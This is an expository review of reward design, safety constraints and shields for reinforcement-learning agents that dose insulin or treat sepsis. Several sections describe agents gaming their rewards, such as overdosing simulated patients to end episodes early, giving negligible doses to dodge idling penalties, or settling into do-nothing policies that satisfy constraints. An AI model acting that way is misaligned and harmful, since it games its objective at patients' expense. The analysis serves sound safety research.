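Suppose a patient's glucose stays at 280 mg/dL, where the Magni risk score is 22. At γ = 0.99, losing 22 points at every step forever costs the agent

22 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,200 points

Suppose a massive overdose would end the episode in an hour, with an average risk score of 100 as glucose falls. The agent would lose about 1,140 points in that hour and none afterwards, so it would score better by overdosing the patient than by leaving glucose high.

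The incentive to end the episode with an overdose is strongest for an agent that has not learned to treat. The median risk score for Fox and colleagues' trained agents was 6.5, which would add up to a penalty of only 650 points if it continued forever. An agent that controls glucose this well has no reason to end the episode, but an agent may never become that skilled if it discovers the overdose first.

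In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) saw this happen in the open-source simulator that Fox and colleagues used. When they rewarded agents with the negative of a glucose risk score, the agents learned to inject more insulin and cause hypoglycaemia, which ended the episode and stopped the negative rewards.

They then compared this kind of reward, with a termination penalty added, with a simpler one that gave 1 point for each step with glucose between 70 and 350 mg/dL, where episodes ended when glucose left that range. They tested two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), on one child, one adolescent and one adult. The table shows the range of average results across the three patients and two ways of presenting the glucose readings.

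| Algorithm | Reward | Episode length (minutes) | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Negative risk | 41–64 | 92–95% |
| PPO | Simple | 213–618 | 42–58% |
| SAC | Negative risk | 36–67 | 92–95% |
| SAC | Simple | 39–137 | 92–98% |

With the negative-risk reward, no agent kept a patient within the limits for much more than an hour on average, even with the termination penalty. These agents overdosed patients but had excellent time in range, because their episodes ended as soon as glucose fell below 70. PPO with the simple reward lasted much longer, but comparing only time in range would make it look far worse, because most of its episodes ended with high glucose.

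The reward was not the only cause. SAC gave too much insulin with the simple reward as well, and no agent controlled glucose safely for much more than ten hours on average. Viroonluecha and colleagues attribute this partly to the delay before insulin acts and partly to meals the agent could not predict.

### How large should a termination penalty be?

Fox and colleagues deducted 100,000 points for extreme glucose. An agent would lose only 2,200 points by leaving glucose at 280 forever, so it can no longer score better by ending the episode. On six virtual patients, the penalty reduced the share of test runs with catastrophically low glucose from 4.2% to 0.2%. Fox and colleagues call the penalty crucial for agents trained from scratch.

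A penalty this large can also discourage treatment. Suppose an agent loses 2,200 points if it leaves glucose at 280, but only 650 if it starts dosing and all goes well, a gain of 1,550. If dosing has a 1.6% chance of causing an immediate crash that ends the episode, the expected penalty outweighs the gain and the agent should do nothing.

The threshold is higher if a crash could come at any time, because discounting reduces the penalty for a later one. With the risk spread evenly, doing nothing becomes the better choice when about 37% of ten-day runs end in a crash. Fox and colleagues' trained agents crashed far less often than this, but an untrained agent dosing at random would almost certainly crash more often. This may help explain why the agents for adolescent#002 stopped dosing.

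For agents already trained on another patient, Fox and colleagues replaced this penalty with a bonus of 100 points at every step. A constant bonus can change the best policy if the task can end early, because a crash forfeits all future bonuses. At γ = 0.99, those bonuses are worth 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 points, a tenth of the original penalty. The bonus also makes the reward positive at any glucose level between about 33 and 623 mg/dL, so an agent in that range has no immediate reason to end the episode. If the task never ended, the bonus would be a form of potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state, and could not change the best policy.

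Viroonluecha and colleagues object that a termination penalty is another setting to tune, and that its proper size depends on episode length. They argue that the penalty should in principle be infinite, since the aim is to avoid termination entirely. Their final reward instead gives 1 point when glucose is between 70 and 180, −100 when it is below 10 or above 1,000, and 0 otherwise.

The next table compares these rewards in a simplified choice. The agent can leave glucose at 280 forever or start dosing. If it doses, it either crashes immediately or matches the control of Fox and colleagues' typical agent, which has an average risk of 6.5 and keeps glucose in range about 73% of the time. For Viroonluecha and colleagues' reward, the figures use their discount factor of 0.999 and assume one reward per decision.

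| Reward | Glucose stays at 280 | Dosing succeeds | Immediate crash | Crash risk above which doing nothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, from scratch | −2,200 | −650 | −100,000 | 1.6% |
| Fox and colleagues, pretrained agent | 7,800 | 9,350 | 0 | 17% |
| Viroonluecha and colleagues | 0 | 730 | −100 | 88% |

The pretrained agent's reward allows about ten times as much crash risk as the original reward. This difference could have contributed to the improvement for adolescent#002 described earlier.

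Viroonluecha and colleagues' reward gives the agent almost no reason to settle for constant high glucose, but it does so by giving a fatal overdose only a small penalty. Under this reward, the agent would accept an 88% chance of killing the patient for a 12% chance of good control, which no clinician would do. Their final design also adds up the points over longer decision intervals, which would further raise the risk of death the agent would accept.

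This reward also gives 0 points at both 200 and 900 mg/dL, so the agent gets no immediate benefit from partly lowering very high glucose. The Magni risk score does not have this problem.

It is hard to judge how much the reward itself helped, because Viroonluecha and colleagues made other changes too and did not measure the contribution of each. They also widened the glucose limits at which episodes ended and had the agent act less often, every 45 minutes for adults and every 15 minutes for children. After these changes, only PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier readings, learned an effective policy. They report that it outperformed the standard controllers they tested.

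Fox and colleagues treated every negative network output as no insulin. This rule changes how easily the agent finds each dose but has little effect on which doses are available, so it should leave the best policy nearly the same. They also scaled the range of doses to each patient's insulin needs. Removing the scaling raised the median risk score from 9.92 to 11.23 in four hard-to-control patients.

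### Penalising an agent for idling

Kwon and colleagues built a reward that directly addresses inaction in their diabetes simulator. If glucose is above 180 mg/dL and the agent takes no action, it loses

0.005 × (glucose − 180)

When glucose is at 250 mg/dL, the agent loses 0.35 points for each five-minute step in which it does nothing. In the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, it gains points for doing nothing: 0.2 between 90 and 140, and 0.1 elsewhere. These terms are meant to separate a do-nothing policy from justified restraint, and they can change the best policy because they depend on the agent's action.

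The main part of the reward compares the agent's proposed action with doing nothing. At each step, a simple model forecasts glucose for the next two hours, once with the action and once without it. The agent receives the total risk in the forecast without the action minus the total risk in the forecast with it. Doing nothing therefore always scores zero on this term, while a helpful action scores above zero and a harmful one below. The other terms in the reward are small compared with this one.

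Suppose glucose would stay at 250 without a dose but fall steadily to 180 over two hours with one. Under Kwon and colleagues' formula, the dose earns about 15 to 17 points, depending on how the formula counts the speed of the fall. The penalty for a 4-unit dose is only 0.025 points. The reward would strongly favor dosing even without the 0.35-point idling penalty, so the idling penalty matters mainly when the forecasts for dosing and not dosing are almost equal.

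The idling penalty also has the loophole described above. Any dose above zero counts as an action, so an agent can give a negligible dose and lose slightly more than 0.005 points instead of 0.35. The forecast term limits this problem because it gives almost no reward for a negligible dose and much more for an effective one.

A reward that compares each action with inaction gives the agent more points for correcting high glucose than for preventing it. Suppose glucose is 130 and a meal is due in 20 minutes. A dose now could prevent a rise, but the forecast leaves out the meal, so it shows no benefit, and the agent loses the 0.2-point bonus by dosing. If the agent waits until glucose reaches 250 and then gives a correction, it can earn 15 points or more.

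Potential-based shaping would avoid this fault. If the potential were the negative of the forecast risk, the agent would lose points as glucose rose and regain them as it fell, so it could not gain by letting the patient get worse first. As another safeguard, Kwon and colleagues use a separate safety cost that counts high and low glucose and that the agents must keep below a limit.

Their reward also addresses Viroonluecha and colleagues' objection to a fixed termination penalty. If glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, the episode ends and the agent loses 2 points for every remaining step. In a one-day episode, this penalty is 576 points at the start and 288 halfway through. Idling loses the agent 2 points per step only when glucose reaches 580 mg/dL, so the agent almost never gains by ending the episode early to escape the idling penalty.

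Kwon and colleagues describe ablations of their glucose-prediction model but not of the parts of the reward, so the effect of the idling terms is unknown. They found that policies with higher rewards also had better time in range, which supports the reward as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the idling terms. The algorithm also matters. On the patients used for training, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range for 83% to 89% of the time with this reward, while the eighth did so for only 37%.

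### Intermediate rewards in intensive care

Many sepsis agents receive a reward only at the end of the stay. *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) tested whether rewards during the stay would change what an agent recommends. It used MIMIC-III records and the same nine treatment choices each hour as the team's earlier sepsis study.

First, they trained a neural network to place each patient's condition inside a ball, with states close to death near the surface and states close to a safe discharge near the centre. The squared distance from the centre, d, serves as a risk score from about 0 to 1. In a version of the network that reads the past 12 hours of data, this score identified patients within 12 hours of death better than the SOFA organ-failure score did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.84, compared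 with 0.72 for SOFA.

They then used d to define two rewards for each hour:

- **Change in risk:** 0.375 × [d(s) − d(s′)]
- **Change in risk plus a penalty:** 3.75 × [d(s) − d(s′)], minus 0.25 × d(s′) whenever d(s′) is above 0.5

In both cases, the agent lost 15 points if the patient died and received 15 × (1 − d) at discharge if the patient survived, so it received more for patients who left in better condition. The table shows how often each policy recommended different treatments when the value estimates of several networks were averaged.

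| Policy | No treatment | Any vasopressor | Higher fluid level, no vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 65.0% | 6% | 9% |
| Change in risk | 26.4% | 43% | 18% |
| Change in risk plus a penalty | 32.2% | 9% | 58% |
| Clinicians | 27.8% | 17% | 32% |

The agent with only a final reward recommended no treatment in more than twice as many states as clinicians did. Adding either intermediate reward brought the share close to the clinicians' level. When Nanayakkara and colleagues averaged the networks' recommendations instead of their value estimates, the share was 52.7% with only a final reward, and 18.3% and 28.6% with the two intermediate rewards. They note that the study behind the AI Clinician also found that no treatment was recommended more often with final rewards alone.

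These figures cover all patients, so they do not show whether patients in the untreated states needed treatment. The value estimates give some reason for concern, because with only a final reward, the median estimated value was high even for patients who would die within 24 hours. With the intermediate rewards, the gap between survivors and non-survivors was clearer, especially when the reward included the penalty.

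### Why did a reward close to shaping change the policy?

The reward for change in risk is almost exactly potential-based. If the potential is Φ(s) = −0.375 × d(s), the shaping formula gives 0.375 × [d(s) − γd(s′)]. The reward leaves out γ, which changes it by less than 0.0004 points an hour at the discount factor of 0.999 that Nanayakkara and colleagues used. The hourly rewards total at most about 0.4 points over a whole stay, compared with 15 points for a death.

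According to the theorem, such a small addition should barely affect which policy is best, yet the share of states with no treatment fell from 65% to 26%. The values of treating and not treating may have been nearly equal in many states, so that a tiny change could reverse the recommendation. Alternatively, at least one of the agents may not have found the best policy for its own reward, and the hourly feedback may have changed what the networks learned from a limited number of records. The final reward may also have contributed. If the comparison agent received the full 15 points for every survivor, it had less incentive to improve the condition in which patients left.

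Nanayakkara and colleagues did not test these explanations. Retraining the agents with identical final rewards, and adding the hourly term at several sizes, would help to distinguish between them. Exact potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, so if the treatment rate still changed greatly under it, the cause would have to be near-ties or the learning process.

The penalty in the other reward does not cancel, so it can change the best policy. It discourages the agent from leaving a patient in a dangerous state, but it also brings back the problem of negative rewards, because a quick death can score higher than a long illness followed by survival. For example, a hypothetical patient who spends a week at d = 0.8 and then leaves the hospital alive at d = 0.3 accumulates hourly penalties of about 31 points after discounting, for a total return of about −20. If the same patient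 dies immediately, the return is about −16.

An agent trained on records can't try a fatal treatment to exploit this, but its value estimates would still contain the wrong ranking. A larger penalty for death would correct the ranking in this case, but it could make the agent too cautious about any treatment that often precedes death in the records.

### More treatment is not evidence of benefit

The two agents with intermediate rewards had similar shares of null actions but recommended very different care. The agent rewarded for change in risk recommended a vasopressor in 43% of states, more than twice as often as clinicians gave one. The agent with the added penalty recommended the higher fluid level without a vasopressor in 58% of states. These policies are unlikely to be equally good for the same patients, but counting null actions would not distinguish them.

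Nanayakkara and colleagues find the heavier use of vasopressors consistent with earlier work and recent medical research. They suspect that the agent with the added penalty recommended fewer vasopressors because clinicians usually gave them to high-risk patients, so the data include few such patients who went without them. They suggest that offline methods designed for such gaps might help.

The paper does not claim that any of the policies would improve care. It points out that off-policy evaluation scores a policy by a fixed reward, so it cannot directly compare agents trained on different rewards. Researchers could score all three policies on a shared outcome such as survival, but the estimate would then have the same problems that made never treating look best in other sepsis records.

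## Do safety constraints prevent inaction or encourage it?

A safety constraint can encourage or prevent inaction, depending on which harms it covers. If it covers only the harms of treatment, a policy that never treats always satisfies it, and training can push an agent towards that policy. If it also covers the harms of leaving patients untreated, a do-nothing policy can violate it.

### A limit on harm instead of a penalty

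In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer takes some harms out of the reward and counts them separately as a cost. The agent then has to solve this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ D

Here J_R(π) is the expected discounted total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the same total for costs, and D is the limit on J_C(π). *TRC* (2023), which describes a method for limiting the worst outcomes, writes the limit as d/(1 − γ), so d works as an average cost per step. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.05 per step corresponds to a discounted total of 5.

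Clinicians may find such a limit easier to set than a penalty. They can say that a patient should spend no more than 1% of the time with low glucose, but it is hard to say how many points to deduct for a low.

Many algorithms turn the problem back into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × [J_C(π) − D]

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost. For any fixed λ, the agent behaves as if the designer had subtracted λ × cost from the reward at every step. The difference from an ordinary penalty is that training adjusts λ:

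λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

If the points in the earlier invented example of a patient with high glucose are divided by ten, leaving glucose high loses 1 point and a dose loses 0.2, so a dose is worth 0.8 points more than withholding. A low now counts as a cost of 1 instead of affecting the reward, and the designer limits the average cost to 0.05 per decision. If a dose has a 10% chance of causing a low, dosing is better when 0.1 × λ is less than 0.8, so λ must be below 8.

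### Why zero dosing always passes

In this example, dosing every time would cause 0.1 lows per decision, twice the limit. The best policy that stays within the limit doses at half of the decisions and leaves glucose high at the other half. Raising the limit to 0.1 would allow the agent to dose every time, while lowering it to zero would allow only a do-nothing policy, because every dose carries some risk.

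Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, prove the general point for one-off treatment decisions. They limit how much a policy may raise the probability of an adverse event above its level without treatment:

average of [π(x) × Δν(x)] ≤ α

Here π(x) is the probability of treating a patient with characteristics x, Δν(x) is how much treatment raises that patient's risk, and α is the limit. A policy that never treats makes the left side zero, so it meets any limit. The paper also shows that a larger multiplier brings the solution closer to never treating. If no candidate policy meets the limit, the paper's procedure recommends treating nobody.

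A policy of never treating can satisfy a safety constraint, but the reward still favours treatment, so the agent should choose that policy only if the constraint rules out every useful alternative. Early in training, however, the agent is unskilled, and zero dosing may be the only way it can find to satisfy the constraint.

The guarantee that zero dosing satisfies the safety constraint also depends on measuring harm relative to no treatment. An insulin agent that controls only extra doses could exceed an absolute limit on low blood sugar even if it gives none, because the background insulin might cause low blood sugar by itself.

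### The multiplier can rise quickly and fall slowly

Suppose early overdoses have pushed the multiplier to 10 and the agent has stopped dosing, so it causes no more lows. With a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 0.05, each update changes the multiplier by

0.1 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.005

The multiplier would take 2,000 violation-free updates to fall to zero, but it can rise much faster. If an untrained agent causes lows at 55% of decisions, the multiplier increases by 0.05 at each update and goes from 0 to 10 in 200 updates.

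Dosing becomes worthwhile again before the multiplier reaches zero. If the agent's doses have a 10% chance of causing a low, the multiplier has to fall below 8, which takes about 400 updates. For a less skilled agent whose doses have a 20% chance, it has to fall below 4, which takes about 1,200. By then the agent may have stopped exploring, as the agents for adolescent#002 did, in which case a lower multiplier alone would not make it try insulin again.

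A strict limit d slows the recovery, because the multiplier can fall by at most η × d in one update, and it cannot fall at all if d is zero.

Even a competent agent can swing between extremes. In the example, always dosing raises the multiplier and never dosing lowers it, so the multiplier hovers around 8 while the agent keeps switching between the two policies. A designer who stops training at the wrong moment could end up with a do-nothing policy, even though the average over training meets the limit.

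A very large fixed penalty can have a similar effect to a multiplier that never falls. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 15,000 points if predicted glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or less. A reading of 280 mg/dL scores about 29 on the paper's risk scale, so the penalty for one predicted low outweighs more than 500 such readings. According to the paper, the penalty forces the agent to be very cautious with insulin when earlier doses are still active and glucose is falling. That caution is justified in those states, but it becomes a problem if an agent that cannot yet predict lows extends it to every state.

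### How Constrained Policy Optimization works

Achiam and colleagues introduced a different approach in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, repeats these steps:

1. Collect data with the current policy.
2. Use the data to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies.
3. Choose the similar policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit.

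"Similar" means that the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by no more than a set amount, on average. The allowed policies make up the trust region. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), staying within this region bounds how far each update can exceed the safety limit or reduce performance. The bound on violations is approximate in practice, because Achiam and colleagues found that the fully guaranteed version would take steps that were too small.

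CPO recalculates the trade-off between reward and safety at each update, so early overdoses don't leave a high penalty multiplier in place for later updates. But zero dosing still satisfies a limit on overdosing alone, and CPO's small policy updates can make it hard to move away from zero. CPO also estimates the value of a dose from the doses the current policy gives, so a policy that almost never treats produces little evidence that treatment would help.

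### The MINT insulin experiment

Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, ran both kinds of constrained agent in a diabetes simulator. They used one virtual adolescent and one pattern of meals over 24 hours. Every five minutes, the agent could give fast-acting bolus insulin, longer-lasting basal insulin or nothing. A hard budget allowed 40 interventions a day, at most 12 of them boluses.

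The two constrained agents, Lagrangian PPO and CPO, also had a cost for each intervention they proposed, with a limit of 40. The constraint therefore limited how often they treated rather than how often they caused low glucose. Lagrangian PPO adds a multiplier to the PPO algorithm. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Time in range | Episodes ended early | Interventions per episode |
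|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the added cost | 12.6% | 40% | 41.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 11.1% | 32% | 30.7 |
| CPO | 11.9% | 44% | 27.0 |
| Soft actor-critic | 64.7% | 0% | 43.8 |
| MINT | 90.9% | 0% | 40.0 |

Some counts exceed 40 because the budget and the table count interventions by different rules.

Lagrangian PPO and CPO failed by giving too little insulin. In almost every episode, glucose was in range for only the first 32 of 288 steps (11.1%) and then settled between 255 and 375 mg/dL. One Lagrangian PPO run averaged only 6.8 interventions a day, which is close to a do-nothing policy.

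No agent in the experiment spent any time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. A shield blocked insulin for every agent when it predicted low glucose, so this result cannot be credited to the constraints.

Mguni and colleagues say that penalizing interventions discourages the treatment that the task needs, but their results suggest that this was not the main cause of the low time in range here. PPO without the penalty reached only 12.6% time in range, so adding the penalty lowered it by at most 1.5 percentage points. Plain PPO also intervened about as often as MINT and still left glucose high, so it must have intervened at the wrong times or with the wrong doses.

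A more likely cause is too little training. PPO and CPO are on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. In 200,000 simulated steps, the two PPO agents made 1,000 gradient updates and CPO made 50 policy updates. Soft actor-critic and MINT, which reuse stored data, made about 195,000 gradient updates. Mguni and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as evidence that constrained reinforcement learning cannot control glucose. They also warn that they tuned the agents on the test episodes they reported and did not test other virtual patients.

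Their inventory task is not medical, but it gives a cleaner comparison because the unconstrained agent could do the task. Plain PPO met 98.6% of customer demand with 68.2 interventions per episode, while Lagrangian PPO, the version with a multiplier, met 61.5% with 40.3. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37.1 percentage points for Lagrangian PPO.

### How MINT kept treating within a budget

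MINT enforces its intervention budget as a hard limit rather than a penalty, so once the budget runs out, the agent can only do nothing. The agent receives the number of interventions it has left and an estimate of how much basal insulin from earlier doses is still active. A selector compares the values of doing nothing, giving a bolus and giving basal insulin, and separate networks choose the dose.

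The agent therefore has a reason to save interventions for when they matter, but it has no multiplier that grows after early mistakes. It intervened in 40 of 288 steps, taking the null action about 86% of the time, and still had the best glucose control. This was possible because each dose of basal insulin continues to act in later steps.

The selector seems to matter most. In a comparison based on one training run, removing it lowered time in range from 91.0% to 61.0%. In one test episode, the agent without the selector used none of its budget in the first 6.25 hours, while glucose climbed to 255 mg/dL. MINT started treating at the first step and kept glucose between 127 and 179 mg/dL all day. Giving the agent an explicit option to do nothing did not make it overuse that option.

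Mguni and colleagues also replaced MINT's hard budget with a fixed penalty of 0.1 for interventions. Time in range rose to 96.7%, but the agent made 82.6 interventions, more than twice the budget. Penalizing treatment therefore does not always lead to undertreatment. This penalty was too weak to keep the agent within the budget, though a much stronger one could have stopped it from treating. The result again comes from a single run on the same virtual patient.

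### Guideline rules for sepsis

A constraint can also limit how often decisions break clinical guidelines. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, tested this on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Their agent chose among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. A decision counted as 1 if it broke rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, and they limited the average to 0.10.

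They tested the constraint with two descriptions of the patient. The basic one used measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the richer one added clinical notes and the pattern of when staff recorded information. The values below are estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, with survival worth +1 and death −1.

| Policy | Estimated value | Decisions that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
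| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Basic description, no constraint | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| Basic description, with constraint | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Richer description, no constraint | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Richer description, with constraint | 0.662 | 5.3% |

The constraint more than halved the violations in both cases, and the estimated value fell only slightly. With the richer description, the constrained policy broke the rules less often than clinicians did.

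These figures do not show whether the policies also treated less. Liang and colleagues give two examples of violations, both involving excessive or badly timed treatment: high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids, and continued aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. A policy that never treated would break neither rule, so it would look safer than the clinicians on both.

The comparison includes values and violations but not how often each policy gave fluids or vasopressors. The small loss in estimated value is somewhat reassuring, although fitted Q-evaluation can overrate withholding treatment. Liang and colleagues describe a zero-treatment policy among their baselines. Its violation rate would be a simple test of the rules, since a do-nothing policy should violate them.

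Both constrained policies also ended well below the 10% limit. They may have withheld more treatment than the limit required, or they may have timed treatment better. Treatment rates in severe states would help distinguish these explanations.

### Counting harm on both sides

The designer can stop a do-nothing policy from passing by adding a second limit, this time on the harms of undertreatment:

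J_low(π) ≤ D_low and J_high(π) ≤ D_high

Each limit has its own multiplier. Suppose that, in the invented example, each decision that leaves glucose high has a cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most 0.6. The agent can then no longer meet every limit by never dosing. It must dose at least 40% of the time to meet this limit and at most 50% of the time to meet the limit on lows.

The second multiplier also speeds up recovery. Suppose the less skilled agent, whose doses have a 20% chance of causing a low, has stopped dosing and the first multiplier is at 10. The second starts at zero and rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 at each update while glucose stays high. Dosing becomes the better choice after about 30 updates, compared with 1,200 when only lows count.

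The two limits can conflict. At a 20% risk, this agent can dose at most 25% of the time without causing too many lows, but it has to dose at least 40% of the time to avoid too many highs. At least one limit is therefore always broken, and neither multiplier can settle until the agent becomes more skilled. If the patient's condition makes better control impossible, the designer has to decide which limit to relax. A constraint on only lows or only highs hides the need for this decision, because the agent can meet it by allowing more of the other.

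A single cost can also cover both high and low glucose, as in Kwon and colleagues' simulator, so an agent cannot reduce it to zero by withholding insulin from a patient with high glucose. However, a limit on the sum lets the agent trade one harm for the other. If the limit is loose enough, the agent could still meet it when a patient's glucose is often high but almost never low.

The reward can also penalise both low and high glucose directly. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts 3 points per unit of time below 70 mg/dL, 2 above 250, and 1 between 180 and 250, so a full day above 250 loses as many points as 16 hours below 70. This reward penalises low glucose more heavily but still gives the agent a strong incentive to correct high glucose, and it does not penalise the dose itself.

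### Minimum-treatment rules

Another option is to require a minimum amount of treatment in defined states. Some systems do this by keeping part of the treatment outside the agent's control, as Kwon and colleagues do with background insulin.

A constraint for sepsis could be based on customary care. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluid until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient), and then starting vasopressors if shock persists. The constraint could count a violation whenever the agent gives no fluid to a patient in shock who has received less than this minimum, or gives no vasopressor when shock persists after fluids.

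Such a rule should require a minimum total dose over several hours, so that negligible doses do not satisfy it. It also needs exceptions, such as for patients who have chosen comfort care or already have too much fluid in their tissues.

The 30 ml/kg minimum is open to dispute. Patients could enter the CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials after one litre of fluid, which is below this minimum for most adults, and mortality was similar in the restrictive and comparison groups. A rigid minimum could therefore classify a reasonable restrictive strategy as unsafe. A lower minimum, combined with a requirement to respond if the patient deteriorates, would fit these trials better.

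### Can the null action count as unsafe?

Whether a safety method prevents inaction or encourages it depends on how the method defines harm. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. They trained an agent on MIMIC-III records and looked for jumps in either direction between zero and the highest dose level, 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

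They then retrained the agent, adding the recent change in vasopressor dose to its description of the patient and a penalty to the training error for any recommendation that differed from the previous dose by more than 0.75. The table shows the results for 2,160 test patients.

| Policy | Patients with a maximum jump | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
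| Original agent | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified agent | 7.87% | 24% | 8.07 |

The null action counts as unsafe under this rule only if it comes immediately after the highest dose. The rule would not penalise an agent for keeping a patient in shock on a zero dose throughout, because the dose never changes. The agent could also withdraw the drug in two steps, from 0.786 to 0.27 and then to zero, without a penalty.

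The rule can even delay necessary treatment. If blood pressure collapses in a patient who is receiving no vasopressor, the rule penalizes moving directly to the highest dose. Starting at the lowest nonzero dose, 0.04, avoids the penalty because the increase from there to the highest dose is 0.746, just under the threshold. But decisions are made every four hours, so this would delay the full dose by four hours.

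The modified agent reduced vasopressor use but still recommended these drugs more often than clinicians gave them, so it did not become a do-nothing policy overall. Jia and colleagues did not test the two changes separately or report whether the reduction affected patients in shock. Their evidence comes from past records, and they estimated values using a model fitted to those records.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Unlike a limit on dose changes, a hazard can combine the patient's condition with the agent's decision. Giving no vasopressor to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure could be one hazard, and giving a high dose to a patient with high blood pressure another. A do-nothing policy would fail such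 an assessment only if the list included hazards of withholding treatment. Liang and colleagues' guideline experiment later tested the same general idea, but neither of its two example rules covers withholding treatment.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, developed a method that can classify the null action as dangerous in its own right. They define a dead-end as a state from which death is unavoidable whatever treatment follows. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose an action a in state s:

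π(a|s) ≤ 1 − (lowest possible probability of death after a)

The lowest possible probability of death assumes the best available treatment from then on. If that probability is at least 80% after withholding treatment, the policy may withhold treatment at most 20% of the time. The rule applies to all 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors in the sepsis data, including giving neither.

Applied literally, the rule can also restrict treatment that helps. In the earlier invented example, severe patients had 60% mortality without treatment and 40% with it. If these are the lowest possible risks, the rule allows a policy to withhold treatment at most 40% of the time and to give it at most 60% of the time. The policy would then have to leave 40% of severe patients untreated, even though treatment lowers their risk of death. Comparing the two risks directly would avoid this.

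Fatemi and colleagues estimated the risks from the MIMIC-III records of 19,611 patients, using one neural network for the risk of death and another for the chance of recovery. They flagged treatments that looked dangerous by both estimates. The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The 12% figure combines all 25 treatment choices, so it does not show how many of the flagged decisions were to withhold treatment.

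Like other methods that learn from records, the networks may have to extrapolate to severely ill patients who went untreated. Fatemi and colleagues note that their networks tend to overestimate values, so dangerous treatments are more likely to go unflagged. Decisions to stop life support could instead make withholding treatment look more dangerous than it was, because their definition of death includes the point at which staff disconnected support or a patient asked to stop treatment.

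The method could also encourage inaction if clinicians took a dead-end flag to mean that treatment was pointless. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method alone to exclude patients from treatment. They intend a flag on a patient's condition as a warning that the patient needs immediate attention.

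## Do safe exploration and shields keep the agent treating?

Safe exploration and shields keep an agent treating patients only if they also guard against too little treatment or fall back on care that already works. Safe exploration limits what an agent may try while it learns. A shield checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the patient. Many of these methods count a zero dose as the safe choice, so they can push an agent towards a do-nothing policy or fail to move it away from one.

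### SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It searches for the best fixed setting, such as a dose or a strength of electrical stimulation, and does not learn a policy that responds to the patient's condition. The designer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, and SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

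1. Estimate the outcome of every setting from the results so far, with a margin for uncertainty.
2. Add a setting to the safe list if its outcome would stay within the safety limit even on a pessimistic estimate.
3. Test a setting on the list that might be the best one, or that might show other settings to be safe.

The pessimistic estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly outcomes can change from one setting to the next. For a risk that must stay below a limit, a new dose x′ joins the list if some dose x already on it satisfies

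u(x) + L × |x′ − x| ≤ limit

Here u(x) is the upper estimate of the risk at dose x, and L is the most the risk can rise per unit of dose.

Suppose an agent chooses how much extra insulin to give each day, in whole units, on top of background insulin. The daily chance of low glucose must stay below 5%, and the designer assumes that each extra unit adds at most 1 percentage point. Starting from zero, the agent can try 1 unit only once it is confident that the risk at zero is below 4%. Even if the patient has no lows, reaching 95% confidence takes 74 days. If the useful dose is 6 units, reaching it one unit at a time takes 444 days. SafeOpt would be faster because its statistical model also uses results from nearby doses, but a short study could still end before the patient received any extra insulin.

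More data will not always help. If background insulin alone causes lows on 4.5% of days, the rule can never allow 1 unit, because adding 1 percentage point for that unit exceeds the 5% limit. The true risk at 6 units might be only 4.8%, which is within the limit, but the search will never try that dose.

Now suppose the search starts from 6 units because the patient's clinic already uses that dose. The same rule stops the agent from moving to 5 or 7 units, so this search is stuck too, but this patient keeps receiving a useful dose. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach from its starting point, so the starting point can determine whether the patient gets treated.

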